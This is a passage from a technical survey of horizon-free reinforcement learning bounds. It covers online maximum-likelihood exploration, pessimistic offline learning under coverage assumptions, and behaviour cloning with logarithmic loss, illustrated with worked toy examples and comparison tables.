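If each chosen model's errors on the earlier data total at most η, then errors above ε can occur only about dη/ε times. Errors between 1/2 and 1 therefore add up to order dη, as do those between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on down to 1/(KH), below which errors no longer matter. There are about log₂(KH) such ranges, so the total is of order dη ln(KH).

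### Setting a few bad episodes aside

This argument needs the model's errors to stay within η up to the current step, but the learner fixes its model at the start of an episode, and that model may be wrong many times before the learner can choose again. Suppose the first room's correct door is blue, but in the chosen model the correct door is red and opens 90% of the time. The agent keeps pulling at the red door, which never opens. Each failure adds 0.68 to the total of h², so an episode of 1,000 steps adds about 680. Applying the eluder argument naively therefore brings back a polynomial dependence on H.

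Wang and colleagues remove such episodes from the sum. An episode is bad if, for some model in the class, the total error plus η more than quadruples during that episode. Totals can't quadruple very often, and there are at most about 13d(log₂(4ηKH))² bad episodes. Each adds at most 1 to the regret. In the other episodes, the total stays below 7η even with the current episode included, so the eluder argument works with 7η in place of η.

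MVP's proof similarly treats the rest of an episode as lost once a count has doubled, but the loss allowed here is larger. For the 72 models, a million episodes and H = 1,000, the bound with its published constants allows up to 130,000 bad episodes, and for H = 1,000,000 up to 200,000. The agent in the example would need only one bad episode to learn, because a thousand failures in a row rule out every model on the list in which the red door is correct.

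### From the model's variance to the real one

The last quantity to bound is Σv. As in MVP's proof, it contains planned values instead of true ones, so the total-variance identity doesn't apply to it directly.

Let V be the true value function of the policy, V̂ its value function in the learned model and Δ = V̂ − V. The variance of a sum of two terms is at most twice the sum of their variances, so Σv is at most 2ΣVar(V) + 2ΣVar(Δ). The total-variance identity implies that ΣVar(V) is close to the sum of the return variances of the policies played.

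The rewards in V̂ and V cancel, so Δ changes from one step to the next only through chance and the model's one-step errors. Expanding the squares along the trajectory, as for the gap in MVP's proof, then shows that ΣVar(Δ) is at most about twice the total error plus a chance term, which the same recursion over powers keeps small. The total error contains √Σv, and solving for Σv shows that Σv is at most of the order of the true variances plus the bound on Σh².

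### The regret bound

Let Varₖ be the variance of the return of the policy played in episode k, and let L = ln(KHN/δ) × ln(KH). Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is of order

√(dL × ΣVarₖ) + dL,

where d is the eluder dimension at scale 1/(KH). This is a second-order bound, since it scales with the variance of the return. As no variance exceeds 1/4, it is never worse than order √(dLK) + dL.

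One H is in ln(KH), which comes from adding up errors over all sizes down to 1/(KH). The other is in ln(KHN/δ), because the proof divides the failure probability among more events when episodes are longer. For the 72 models and a million episodes, increasing H from 1,000 to a million raises L from about 580 to about 960 and the leading term by 29%. Wang and colleagues conjecture that a finer analysis could remove H altogether, as they do for a finite class in their companion theorem about fixed datasets.

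Wang and colleagues (2024) had analysed the same kind of algorithm for contextual bandits, where each episode has one step. Its regret there is of order √(dℓ × ΣVar) + dℓ, where ℓ = ln(KN/δ) and N is the number of candidate reward distributions. The model-based bound for long episodes has the same form, up to logarithms. Wang and colleagues also treated long episodes by learning the distribution of the return instead of the dynamics, but those bounds grow polynomially with H.

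In the corridor with H = 10, the best policy's return has a variance of only 0.0003. A policy that wastes the first six steps and then plays perfectly reaches the prize 51% of the time, and its return has a variance of 0.25. Once the agent has settled on good policies, each further episode therefore adds about 800 times less to ΣVarₖ than it would in the worst case. The bound benefits from this because it uses the variances of the policies the agent actually plays. A bound that used the largest variance of any policy would gain nothing here, because it would count the 0.25 even if the agent never played that policy.

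A first-order bound, which scales with the value of the best policy, follows because the variance of a return G between 0 and 1 is at most its mean, and the mean is at most the optimal value V⋆. The regret is therefore of order √(dLKV⋆) + dL. This is of limited use for rewards, since an agent whose best policy earns 0.01 can't have regret above 0.01 per episode. Wang and colleagues make this point and add that such bounds make more sense for costs. But 1 − G has the same variance as G, so Varₖ is also at most 1 minus the value of the policy played. Substituting this and solving for the regret replaces V⋆ by 1 − V⋆, which makes the bound small when the best policy rarely fails.

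If the true dynamics are deterministic, every Varₖ is zero and only the dL term of the bound remains. The learner doesn't have to know this in advance, and its class may contain many random models. Suppose the corridor's doors never jam, and the learner adds an opening probability of 1 to its list, for a total of 80 models. For H = 1,000, the bound is about 3,500 after a million episodes and 5,800 after a billion, ignoring constants. A bound proportional to √K would grow by a factor of about 32 over the same range.

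The method also carries over to continuous time, where the number of steps depends only on how often one looks. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-Dependent Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, bound the regret by

d² + d√(Σ(gap²) + ΣVar),

where d measures the complexity of the model class and the gaps are the times between measurements. In an episode that lasts 10 units of time, 100 evenly spaced measurements contribute 1 to the first sum, and 10,000 contribute 0.01. Cutting the episode into more steps lowers this bound.

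### What generality costs in a tabular problem

A tabular problem has infinitely many possible models, so N has to be replaced by the number needed to approximate all of them closely. The logarithm of that number is about S²A ln(KHS), and d is at most SA. The regret is then of order

S^1.5·A·√(ΣVarₖ) + S³A², ignoring logarithms.

The table compares this with the specialised bounds for S = 10 and A = 5. Every variance is set to its maximum of 1/4, and constants and logarithms are omitted.

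| Result | Leading term | Burn-in term | Informative after | Dependence on H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (2025) | 79√K | 25,000 | 41,000 episodes | logarithmic |
| MVP (2020) | 7.1√K | 500 | 690 episodes | logarithmic |
| Zhou and colleagues (2026) | 7.1√K | 12.5 billion | 12.5 billion episodes | none |

The general proof gives a weaker bound than MVP's because it includes a factor of S²A, for learning the whole transition table, for each of up to SA surprises, while MVP's bonus only has to cover one average per state-action pair. The new leading term is smaller than √(SAK) only if the average variance of the return is below 1/(S²A), which is 0.002 here and 0.02 for the original corridor. With H = 10, the corridor easily meets that condition.

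Similar bounds existed for small, tabular problems before this theorem. EULER's bound already shrank with the largest variance in the problem, and Wang and colleagues credit two later papers with second-order bounds for tabular problems, one by Zhou, Zhang and Du from 2023 and one by Zhang, Chen and colleagues on a modified MVP. In the tabular case, the maximum-likelihood approach offers a simpler algorithm and proof. It is mainly useful for classes such as the million-room corridor, where S is large but N and d are small. It still doesn't cover linear MDPs, because it has to fit the full dynamics.

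### Planning may be intractable

These results concern the number of episodes, not the computation needed to find the most favourable pair of a model and a policy. Wang and colleagues state that their algorithm is not computationally tractable.

With 72 models, the learner can plan in each one in turn. But if it knows only that the corridor's transition probabilities are all multiples of 0.01, there are more than 10⁶⁶ models. The regret bound depends only on the logarithm of that number, about 153, but a search would have to go through every model.

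MVP doesn't need to search over models because each state-action pair has its own bonus, so it can work backwards from the last step and treat each pair separately. The likelihood condition ties the pairs together, since a model can be optimistic about one pair only if it fits the data well enough elsewhere. The same model must also be used at every step of the episode, so the learner can't choose the most favourable probabilities separately for each state and step.

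The difficulty largely disappears for H = 1. A learner can then find each action's most favourable plausible value by binary search, as Wang and colleagues (2024) note. On real datasets, their contextual-bandit algorithm, implemented with neural networks, outperformed a version based on squared errors. Long episodes may therefore take more computing time than single decisions, even if they don't need more data.

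Hu, Qian and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Double Oracle Efficiency*, try to reduce how often the learner has to fit a model and plan in it. They assume a subroutine for each task (maximum likelihood will do for the fitting) and count the calls. The optimistic algorithm above calls both subroutines before every episode. Theirs achieves regret of order √K in tabular problems with about H ln ln K calls to each if K is known in advance, and H ln K if it isn't. For a million episodes of 1,000 steps, with K known, that is a few thousand calls instead of a million, whatever the number of states and actions. For linear MDPs with infinitely many states, they need equally few calls, but the regret rises to order K^(3/4). Each call counts as one operation, however long the planning takes, and the number of calls still grows in proportion to H.

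## What changes when the data were collected in advance?

In medicine, education and robotics, trial and error can be too expensive or dangerous, so a learner may have only records of what someone else did. Offline reinforcement learning is the study of learning from such records, without collecting more data. The dataset here consists of K episodes of H steps each, or KH transitions. The learner is judged by how far its policy's performance falls short of a comparison policy's.

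A fixed dataset makes part of the problem easier, because the learner doesn't have to explore, loses no reward while it learns and fits its model only once. But it can't fill gaps in its data by trying new actions, as an online agent would. If the agent that recorded the data always opened red doors in the corridor, the dataset contains nothing about the blue ones, however many episodes it has.

When the data were collected in advance, learning depends on their coverage. Theorists use a coefficient to measure how poorly the dataset covers what the comparison policy would visit. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a large coefficient increases the amount of data needed even in structurally simple problems, and an infinite one makes reliable improvement impossible without further assumptions.

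*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) compares offline learning with supervised learning. In classification, n labelled examples give an estimate of any given classifier's error rate that is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ. In offline reinforcement learning, recorded returns directly measure only the policy that produced them. Another policy can be evaluated by weighting each episode by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities of taking the recorded actions. But if the recording agent chose between two doors by coin toss at every step, its actions match those of a given deterministic policy in only one episode out of 2ᴴ on average, or about one in a billion for H = 30. A learned model avoids this "curse of horizon" because it can combine transitions from different episodes, as trajectory synthesis does.

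### Why pessimism replaces optimism

An optimistic agent that learns online tries the actions it overrates, and the results correct its estimates. A learner with a fixed dataset can't test its estimates this way. If it picks the policy with the highest estimated value, it tends to pick one that it overestimates, often because the policy relies on actions that the data cover poorly.

As in Li and colleagues' algorithm, a pessimistic learner scores each policy π by its lowest value V̂(π) among the models that fit the data, and picks the policy π̂ with the highest score. Let π₀ be the comparison policy and V the true value. If the true model is among those that fit, V̂ never exceeds V, and so

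V(π₀) − V(π̂) ≤ V(π₀) − V̂(π̂) ≤ V(π₀) − V̂(π₀).

The first inequality holds because V̂(π̂) is at most V(π̂), and the second because π̂ has the highest score. Only π₀ appears on the right, so the data need to cover only what π₀ does. With optimism, the bound from the same argument depends on the error for the policy the learner chooses, which is acceptable online because playing that policy produces data about it.

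In a tabular problem, the learner can subtract a penalty instead of searching over models. Chen and colleagues analyse this method for discounted problems, using the update

Q(s, a) = max{ r(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a)V(s′) − b(s, a), 0 }.

This is the counterpart of MVP's update. It subtracts a penalty b instead of adding a bonus, and it keeps values from falling below 0 instead of capping them at 1.

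### When the data cover every state and action

Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) proved the first nearly horizon-free bounds for offline episodic problems in *Nearly Horizon-Free Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They assume time-homogeneous dynamics, a total reward of at most 1 and a dataset in which every state-action pair makes up at least a share d_m of the KH transitions, so d_m can't exceed 1/(SA). Their learner estimates transition probabilities by counting and rewards by averaging, then uses the estimated model as if it were true, without pessimism.

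Ignoring logarithms, including those of H, they obtain two bounds once K is at least of order 1/d_m:

- The error in evaluating a given policy is at most √(1/(Kd_m)).
- The gap between the optimal policy and the best policy for the estimated model is at most √(1/(Kd_m)) + S/(Kd_m).

They also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(1/(Kd_m)) for either task.

The horizon cancels because longer episodes also supply more data. Every state-action pair has at least KHd_m observations, so a step at which the next state's value has variance v contributes an error of about √(v/(KHd_m)). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, H such errors add up to at most √(H × Σv/(KHd_m)), which is √(Σv/(Kd_m)). Ren and colleagues bound Σv using a recursion over powers of the value function. The total-variance identity doesn't immediately give a bound, because the error formula combines the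 true values with the states that the policy would reach in the estimated model. Their bound has to cover every state the policy might reach, whereas MVP's proof needed one only along the states the agent had visited.

The extra term S/(Kd_m) arises because the chosen policy depends on the same data as the model. Ren and colleagues suspect that the factor of S is an artifact of the proof. For discounted problems, Chen and colleagues avoid a large burn-in with a leave-one-out argument, which separates the estimated values from the data used to average them. Ren and colleagues note that earlier decoupling arguments for discounted problems don't carry over directly to episodic ones.

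If the data are spread evenly over the corridor's ten pairs, d_m is 0.1. For ε = 0.1, the bound then requires 1,000 + 500 = 1,500 episodes, the same as MVP's figure before constants and logarithms.

However, no policy can spread its data evenly over the corridor. The agent visits the prize room at most once per episode, so the room's two actions together make up at most 1/H of all transitions, and d_m is at most 1/(2H). A recording agent that opens doors at random needs about 21 steps on average to reach the prize and spends the rest of the episode outside. The same bound then gives about 300,000 episodes for H = 1,000 and 300 million for H = 1,000,000, so the number of episodes again grows linearly with H.

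This growth comes from the coverage measure, not from the corridor. In long episodes, the random agent and the best policy both open the correct third door about 1.25 times per episode. Making the episodes longer adds nothing to learn. But a bound based on d_m is calculated as if every step used the pair with the least data.

The result also extends to some linear MDPs. Ren and colleagues assume that there are d known "anchor" pairs whose features can be averaged to give those of any other pair, and that the dataset contains only these anchors. The number of features d then replaces S in the second term, and the leading term stays the same. This bound is far better than the online bound of d^5.5·√K + d^6.5, but the assumption is strong. The assumption guarantees that the estimated transition probabilities are never negative, which ordinary regression does not.

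### Maximum likelihood with the worst plausible model

Requiring the data to cover every state-action pair is unrealistic when the state space is large. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) requires only that the data cover the comparison policy and that the true dynamics belong to a known class of N models. Like the optimistic maximum-likelihood algorithm, its algorithm keeps the models whose log-likelihood is within β of the highest, but it then plans pessimistically over them. It is no easier to compute than the optimistic algorithm.

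Uehara and Sun's coverage coefficient depends on the class of models. For each candidate model, they divide its average squared error where the comparison policy goes by its average squared error under the distribution that generated the data, and take the largest ratio. In the million-room corridor with known colours, every candidate is equally wrong about all the correct doors. If most rooms never appear in the records, a ratio of visit frequencies would be infinite, but this coefficient is at most 2 as long as half the recorded transitions come from correct doors.

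Their bound covers any comparison policy, including one whose actions depend on the whole history, but it grows with the horizon. They work with discounted rewards of up to 1 per step and bound the gap by (1 − γ)⁻²√(CL/n), where C is the coverage coefficient, L = ln(N/δ) and n is the number of transitions. Replacing 1/(1 − γ) with H, setting n = KH and rescaling returns to at most 1 gives √(HCL/K).

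Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed the same algorithm and removed the factor of H. They measure a model's error by the squared Hellinger distance from the truth and define coverage separately for each step of the episode:

C is the largest ratio, over all steps and candidate models, of the model's average error on the state-action pairs π₀ visits at that step to its average error on the K state-action pairs recorded at that step.

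They set β = 4L and let Var be the variance of the comparison policy's return. With high probability, the performance gap is then at most of order

√(C × Var × L/K) + CL/K.

For a finite class of models this contains no H, not even in a logarithm.

Suppose C = 10, K = 10,000 and L = 20, which corresponds to about 24 million candidate models when δ = 0.05. Then CL/K = 0.02. The bound is √0.005 + 0.02 ≈ 0.091 if the return has the maximum variance of 1/4, and 0.02 if the variance is zero. A hundred times as much data reduces these bounds to about 0.0073 and 0.0002, because the first term shrinks like 1/√K and the second like 1/K.

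These figures leave out large constants. With the constants from the published proof included, the bound falls below 1 only after about 1.3 million episodes if the variance is zero, and 1.5 million if it is 1/4. The theorem is therefore informative about rates, but not about how many records a particular application needs.

### Why the logarithm of H disappears, and when it returns

The only fact the proof needs about the data is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true model stays on the list and the kept model used in the proof has a total error of at most 22L over all KH recorded transitions. The dataset never changes, so the learner needs this guarantee only once, and L contains neither K nor H.

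Because the algorithm is pessimistic, the gap is at most the error in evaluating π₀. We use the simulation lemma to write this error as a sum over the steps of an episode, and the mean-difference lemma to bound each step in terms of a variance and a model error. After applying Cauchy–Schwarz, we need to bound the total model error along an episode of π₀. By the definition of C, this is at most C times the average total error in a recorded episode, or 22CL/K.

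The online bound uses the eluder dimension where the offline bound uses coverage, which adds a factor of ln(KH). The online proof also has to compare the random totals of the episodes played with their expected values, once for each power in its recursion, and divide δ among these comparisons. In the offline proof, the corresponding sums are already expectations over episodes of π₀, so one step of the variance argument is enough, without higher powers.

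The logarithm returns if the class of models is infinite, because the proof then needs a finite set of approximations, as it does online. Since the log-likelihood adds up KH terms, the approximations must have errors of order 1/(KHS) to keep the total error small. For tabular problems, this gives a gap of order

S√(A × C × Var × ln(KHS/δ)/K) + S²AC ln(KHS/δ)/K.

For the corridor with K = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, raising H from 1,000 to a million increases the logarithm from about 21 to about 28.

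### How the horizon can return through coverage

The bound is "completely horizon-free" for a given C, but C can grow with H. Suppose an agent starts in a hall with two exits. One gives an immediate reward of 0.8 and nothing afterwards. The other leads to a room that gives a reward of 1/H for each step the agent stays. Staying is safe in one model, but in the other each attempt to stay has a 1/H chance of putting the agent outside permanently. The expected total reward for entering and staying is almost 1 in the first model and about 0.63 in the second, so the best exit depends on which model is true.

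The recording agent chooses every action by tossing a coin. It enters the room in half the episodes and, once inside, chooses to stay once on average, so K episodes contain about K/2 attempts to stay. With H = 1,000 and K = 1,000, there are about 500 attempts. Even if staying does carry a risk of falling, there is a 61% chance that none of these attempts ends in a fall. No method can reliably choose the right exit from such data, and the number of episodes needed grows in proportion to H. An online agent could enter the room and make up to 999 attempts in a single episode.

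If we pool all steps, the policy of entering and staying makes about 2H times as many attempts to stay per episode as the recorded data contain, so C is about 2H. Wang and colleagues' definition is stricter because it compares each step separately. Only about one recorded episode in 2ʰ includes an attempt to stay at step h, so with 1,000 episodes the attempts usually run out soon after step 10, which makes C infinite. Separating the steps is unnecessary, because an attempt at step 3 is as informative as one at step 300. The proof uses only the totals over all steps, so it also works with the pooled ratio, which is never larger but still grows with H in this example.

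Wang and colleagues define C from the recorded state-action pairs themselves, which lets them allow an adversary to choose the recorded actions. Uehara and Sun instead define C by averaging over the distribution of a fixed recording policy. Wang and colleagues state that their horizon-free result does not hold under that definition, and they leave this case open.

The recording policy guarantees coverage if it visits every state-action pair with probability at least ρ at every step. In that case, C is at most 2/ρ once K reaches 2 ln(SAH/δ)/ρ². For ten pairs, ρ = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this threshold is about 9,800 episodes if H = 1,000 and 15,300 if H = 1,000,000, so the amount of data required again grows with log H. No policy can meet the visiting condition in the corridor, because every episode is in the first room at step 1.

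### What caution costs

Pessimism can also reduce the learner's reward when data are limited. In the hall, a pessimistic learner takes the certain 0.8 until it can rule out the risky model. With Wang and colleagues' threshold and δ = 0.05, ruling it out takes about 14,750 attempts to stay, none ending in a fall, or 29,500 recorded episodes for H = 1,000. If staying is safe, the learner gives up about 0.2 in the meantime.

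*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) constructs a two-model problem in which planning for the worst case does badly, and favours a Bayesian approach that averages over plausible models. In the hall, a learner that initially considers both models equally likely would assign the safe model a probability of 62% after 500 attempts without a fall. It would value the room at about 0.86 and enter. Uehara and Sun also propose a Bayesian algorithm without explicit pessimism, but its guarantee holds on average over the prior distribution of models, whereas the pessimistic guarantee holds for each model in the class.

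### Results from 2025 and 2026

For discounted tabular problems, the known limits are consistent with horizon-free bounds. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a lower bound of order SC/((1 − γ)³ε²) transitions, where C is a ratio of visit frequencies. If we write H for 1/(1 − γ) and allow an error of ε times the largest possible return, the bound becomes HSC/ε² transitions, or SC/ε² batches of H transitions each. The survey describes a pessimistic algorithm with a variance-based penalty as optimal. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reviews sharper bounds. At each state-action pair, these multiply the mismatch between the target policy's visits and the data by the standard deviation of the reward plus the next state's value. A poorly covered pair therefore adds little to the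 error bound if its outcome is nearly certain.

The coverage problem remains even when the task runs forever. Zurek, Zamir and Chen (2025), in *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL*, show that a learner that maximises long-run average reward needs data both on the states where the target policy spends its time in the long run and on the states that the policy only passes through.

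Powers of H remain in more general settings. Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2026), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, study problems in which every policy's value function is linear in d known features. Earlier work had shown that this assumption and good coverage are not enough for efficient learning. With whole recorded trajectories, they need on the order of C³H⁷d³/ε² trajectories to find a good policy and C⁵H⁷d³/ε² to evaluate one. Even if returns can reach H, rescaling them would remove only two of the seven powers of H. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studies learning from only comparisons between whole episodes. Its bound contains the term H²√(C/n) for returns of up to H, so a factor of H remains after rescaling.

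However, *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) adapts the total-variance argument to a learner that is penalized for straying from a reference policy. When returns are of order H, the variances under the optimal policy add up to at most 2H², which becomes a constant once returns are rescaled to order 1.

### Online and offline guarantees compared

The table shows regret divided by K so that it is comparable with a performance gap. For offline learning, Var is the variance of the comparison policy's return. For online learning, it is the variance of the return averaged over the policies played. The rates omit constants and all logarithms except L = ln(N/δ).

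| Result | Data and assumptions | Measure | Rate | Dependence on H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVP (2020) | agent explores; tabular | regret per episode | √(SA/K) + S²A/K | logarithmic |
| Zhou and colleagues (2026) | agent explores; tabular | regret per episode | √(SA/K) + S⁸A³/K | none |
| Wang and colleagues (2025) | agent explores; N models, eluder dimension d | regret per episode | √(d × Var × L/K) + dL/K | logarithmic |
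| Ren and colleagues (2021) | fixed data; every pair has a share d_m | evaluation error | √(1/(Kd_m)) | logarithmic, and through d_m |
| Ren and colleagues (2021) | fixed data; every pair has a share d_m | performance gap | √(1/(Kd_m)) + S/(Kd_m) | logarithmic, and through d_m |
| Uehara and Sun (2021), rescaled | fixed data cover π₀; N models | performance gap | √(HCL/K) | polynomial |
| Wang and colleagues (2025) | fixed data cover π₀ at every step; N models | performance gap | √(C × Var × L/K) + CL/K | only through C |
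| Wang and colleagues (2025) | fixed data cover π₀ at every step; tabular | performance gap | S√(A × C × Var/K) + S²AC/K | logarithmic, and through C |

Which offline bound is smaller in a tabular problem depends on the variance and the number of episodes. Suppose that S = 10, A = 5 and the data are spread evenly at every step, so that d_m = 1/50 and C is at most 50. After K = 1 million episodes, Ren and colleagues' bound is about 0.008, while Wang and colleagues' is about 0.10 if the variance is 1/4 and 0.025 if it is zero. With zero variance, Wang and colleagues' bound becomes the smaller one after about 12 million episodes, because it then shrinks like 1/K, while the leading term of Ren and colleagues' bound still shrinks like 1/√K.

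## Does imitating an expert avoid the horizon too?

In imitation learning, the learner sees an expert's states and actions but no rewards, and tries to get as much total reward as the expert, who need not be optimal. This approach suits tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to score, such as driving a car.

The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning of the expert's actions. Given K expert episodes, the learner chooses from N candidate policies the one that best predicts the recorded actions. The performance gap is now measured against the expert. The learner neither estimates transition probabilities nor plans, yet the classical theory suggested that episode length still mattered.

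### The classical argument

A cloned policy that makes a mistake may end up in a state the expert never visits. The expert's demonstrations include no examples of what to do there, so the policy makes more mistakes. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that such errors compound and derived a regret bound that grows quadratically with the episode length H.

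Suppose the learned policy disagrees with a deterministic expert on a fraction e of the steps in the expert's episodes. An episode contains eH disagreements on average, so the probability of at least one is at most eH. After the first disagreement, the agent may lose the whole return, so if returns are at most 1, the gap between the expert's expected return and the agent's is at most eH. Standard supervised-learning theory bounds e by about L/K, where L = ln(N/δ), so the gap is at most of order HL/K. If the reward at each step can instead be as large as 1, the bound becomes H²L/K, but only because returns can then be as large as H.

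Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that neither half of this argument can be improved on its own. In some three-state problems, the gap is of order eH. The error rate e may also be no better than 1/K, even with KH recorded actions, because the actions within an episode can depend on each other.

But the two worst cases don't occur together. Take H = 1,000 and K = 1,000, and suppose a candidate policy is wrong at 1% of steps. If its mistakes are spread evenly, it disagrees with the expert about ten times in every recorded episode, and the learner will reject it. If the policy is instead wrong throughout 1% of episodes and perfect in the rest, the chance that no recorded episode reveals a mistake is about 1 in 23,000. In a large class, some policy like this may survive. But it fails in only 1% of episodes, so the gap is at most 0.01, whereas the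 classical bound, H times the per-step error rate, is 10.

### Counting episodes instead of steps

Foster and colleagues therefore measure errors over whole trajectories. Their learner uses the logarithmic loss, which means that it picks the policy with the largest sum of ln π(a | s) over all recorded steps. The transition probabilities contribute the same amount for every candidate, so this is maximum likelihood with each episode as a single observation. By the same likelihood argument as for transition models, with probability at least 1 − δ,

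h² ≤ ln(N/δ)/K,

where h² is the squared Hellinger distance between the trajectories of the learned policy and those of the expert.

For a deterministic expert, a small h² implies a small performance gap:

1. Let ρ be the probability that, somewhere in an expert episode, the learned policy would have chosen a different action.
2. Trajectories on which the two policies agree throughout contribute equally to both values. The others have probability ρ under the expert and can cost at most 1 each, so the gap is at most ρ.
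3. Let X be the product of the probabilities that the learned policy gives to the expert's actions in an episode. Then ρ = 1 − E[X] and h² = 1 − E[√X].
4. Since 1 − X is at most 2(1 − √X), ρ is at most 2h².

The argument does not depend on what happens after a mistake, so errors cannot compound. Foster and colleagues use slightly looser inequalities and obtain a gap of at most 8 ln(2N/δ)/K.

In the corridor, a policy picks one colour for each of the three rooms, so there are N = 8 candidates. For a gap of 0.1 with δ = 0.05, the classical bound requires about 51,000 expert episodes if H = 1,000 and 51 million if H = 1,000,000, before constants. At both lengths, the new bound requires 51 episodes before constants, or 462 with the published constants. Both bounds overestimate the number needed here, because a single episode in which the expert reaches the prize reveals all three correct doors.

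The logarithmic loss isn't essential in this simple case. If every candidate policy is deterministic and one of them is the expert, a learner that chooses the policy with the fewest wrong actions will find one with no errors on the data, and gets the same rate. Foster and colleagues prefer the logarithmic loss because it also handles random policies and imperfect optimization.

### Experts who act at random

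Two identical policies that both toss coins will often choose different actions, so ρ is no longer useful. For random experts, Foster and colleagues compare the trajectory distributions directly and prove a gap of order

√(σ²L/K) + L ln K/K,

where σ² is the part of the return's variance that comes from the expert's own random choices. By the total-variance identity, σ² is at most the variance of the return, however long the episode. It is zero for a deterministic expert, which brings back the faster 1/K rate apart from a logarithm.

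This bound resembles the second-order bound of Wang and colleagues for offline learning, but it needs no coverage coefficient. The data come from the same policy that the learner is trying to imitate, so they cover the states that policy visits.

| Bound on the gap, without constants or ln K | Return at most 1 | Each reward at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Classical argument, deterministic expert | HL/K | H²L/K |
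| Logarithmic loss, deterministic expert | L/K | HL/K |
| Logarithmic loss, random expert | √(σ²L/K) + L/K | √(σ²L/K) + HL/K, with σ² up to H² |

### What has to stay fixed as H grows

These bounds don't depend on H if returns are at most 1 and the complexity of the policy class, L, doesn't grow with H. The dynamics may change from step to step because the learner never estimates them, but the policy has to share its structure across steps.

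A tabular problem has A^S deterministic stationary policies, so ln N is S ln A, or about 3.5 in the corridor. If the policy may follow a separate rule at every step, ln N becomes HS ln A, about 3,500 for H = 1,000, and the factor of H returns. The expert is also nonstationary in the two-state problem where the best plan is to leave on the last step, but if the learner knows that the expert leaves at some fixed step, there are only H candidates and ln N = ln H. Infinite classes with a fixed number of parameters also typically add a logarithm of H, and richer classes can add a power of H.

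The 1/K rate is the best possible in general. Suppose each episode has a 1/K chance of starting in a rare state and staying there, and two possible experts press different buttons in that state. With probability about 37%, none of the K recorded episodes includes that state. The learner then has to guess, and a wrong guess loses the whole return in one episode out of K on average. Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound of this order for deterministic experts, and one of order σ/√K for random experts.

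Both lower bounds also apply to interactive learners, which play their own policy and ask the expert what to do in the states they reach. The best-known interactive method is DAgger, from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). Its bound is μHL/K, where μ is the most return that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards. With returns of at most 1, this is better than L/K only if μ is below 1/H. Interaction helps more when each step has its own separate rule. It can also help for reasons unrelated to length. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which the expert's first move is very hard to copy, but an interactive learner can easily learn to correct a wrong first move at the second step.

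### Experiments with up to 500 steps

Foster and colleagues trained neural networks to copy expert networks of the same architecture. They varied the episode length H and rescaled rewards so that the expert's average return didn't grow with it. In Walker2d, where a simulated figure learns to walk by controlling six joints, the gap between the expert's return and the copy's hardly changed as H rose from 50 to 500. In the Atari game BeamRider, the gap shrank slightly, perhaps because longer episodes contain more data.

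The gap grew slightly with H in a driving game, and more clearly in a task where a small language model had to close brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert, which has to be more complex when there are more brackets to close. The product of the norms of its weight matrices, a rough measure of complexity, grew with H, which fits the theory but doesn't rule out other causes.

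The success in Walker2d may not be typical of continuous control. Two deterministic policies whose steering angles always differ by 0.001 never choose the same action, so their squared Hellinger distance is 1 even if they drive almost identically. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that learning a continuous expert to the accuracy Foster and colleagues' theorem needs is therefore not feasible. A learner can instead make the difference in angle small, but if the dynamics double the deviation at every step, an error of 0.001 exceeds 1 after ten steps.

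*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that if the learned policy is simple and smooth, errors can grow exponentially with H, even when the system is stable and the expert is smooth and deterministic. In unstable systems, no method that learns only from recorded data can always avoid this growth. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that a learner can reduce the compounding of errors by predicting the expert's actions from past states, which is one effect of choosing several actions at a time.

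### When no candidate matches the expert

The bounds of Foster and colleagues assume realizability. Without it, the logarithmic loss can favour the wrong policy, and longer episodes make this more likely.

Suppose an expert presses a green or a red button at every step. The expert presses green throughout, except in alarm episodes, which make up 1 in 10,000 and call for red throughout. Another 7% of episodes are drills, in which green is still correct. The learner has two candidates:

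- Policy A is perfect except in alarms, where it presses a random button at every step.
- Policy B is perfect except in drills, where its first press is red with probability 1/5.

If only a flawless episode earns the reward of 1, A loses about 0.0001 of reward per episode on average and B loses 0.014. But A's logarithmic loss is ln 2 at every step of an alarm, which averages 0.00007H per episode, while B's averages 0.07 × ln(5/4) ≈ 0.016 regardless of the episode's length. Once episodes are longer than about 225 steps, a learner that minimizes logarithmic loss and has enough data therefore picks B, even though B fails 140 times as often.

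This example is adapted from Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They compare the learned policy with the best candidate. If the best candidate's squared Hellinger distance from the expert is m, the learned policy's squared distance is of order Cm plus a statistical error that vanishes as K grows. For a deterministic expert and returns of at most 1, the performance gap is of the same order. They prove that with the logarithmic loss, C can be as large as H ln W even with unlimited data, where W is the largest ratio of the expert's probability for an action to a candidate's. In this example, W is 2.

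Foster and colleagues also have a horizon-free guarantee for imperfect classes, but it measures the mismatch by the chi-squared divergence, which can be enormous even when the Hellinger distance is small. For policy A and H = 1,000, the divergence is about 10²⁹⁷.

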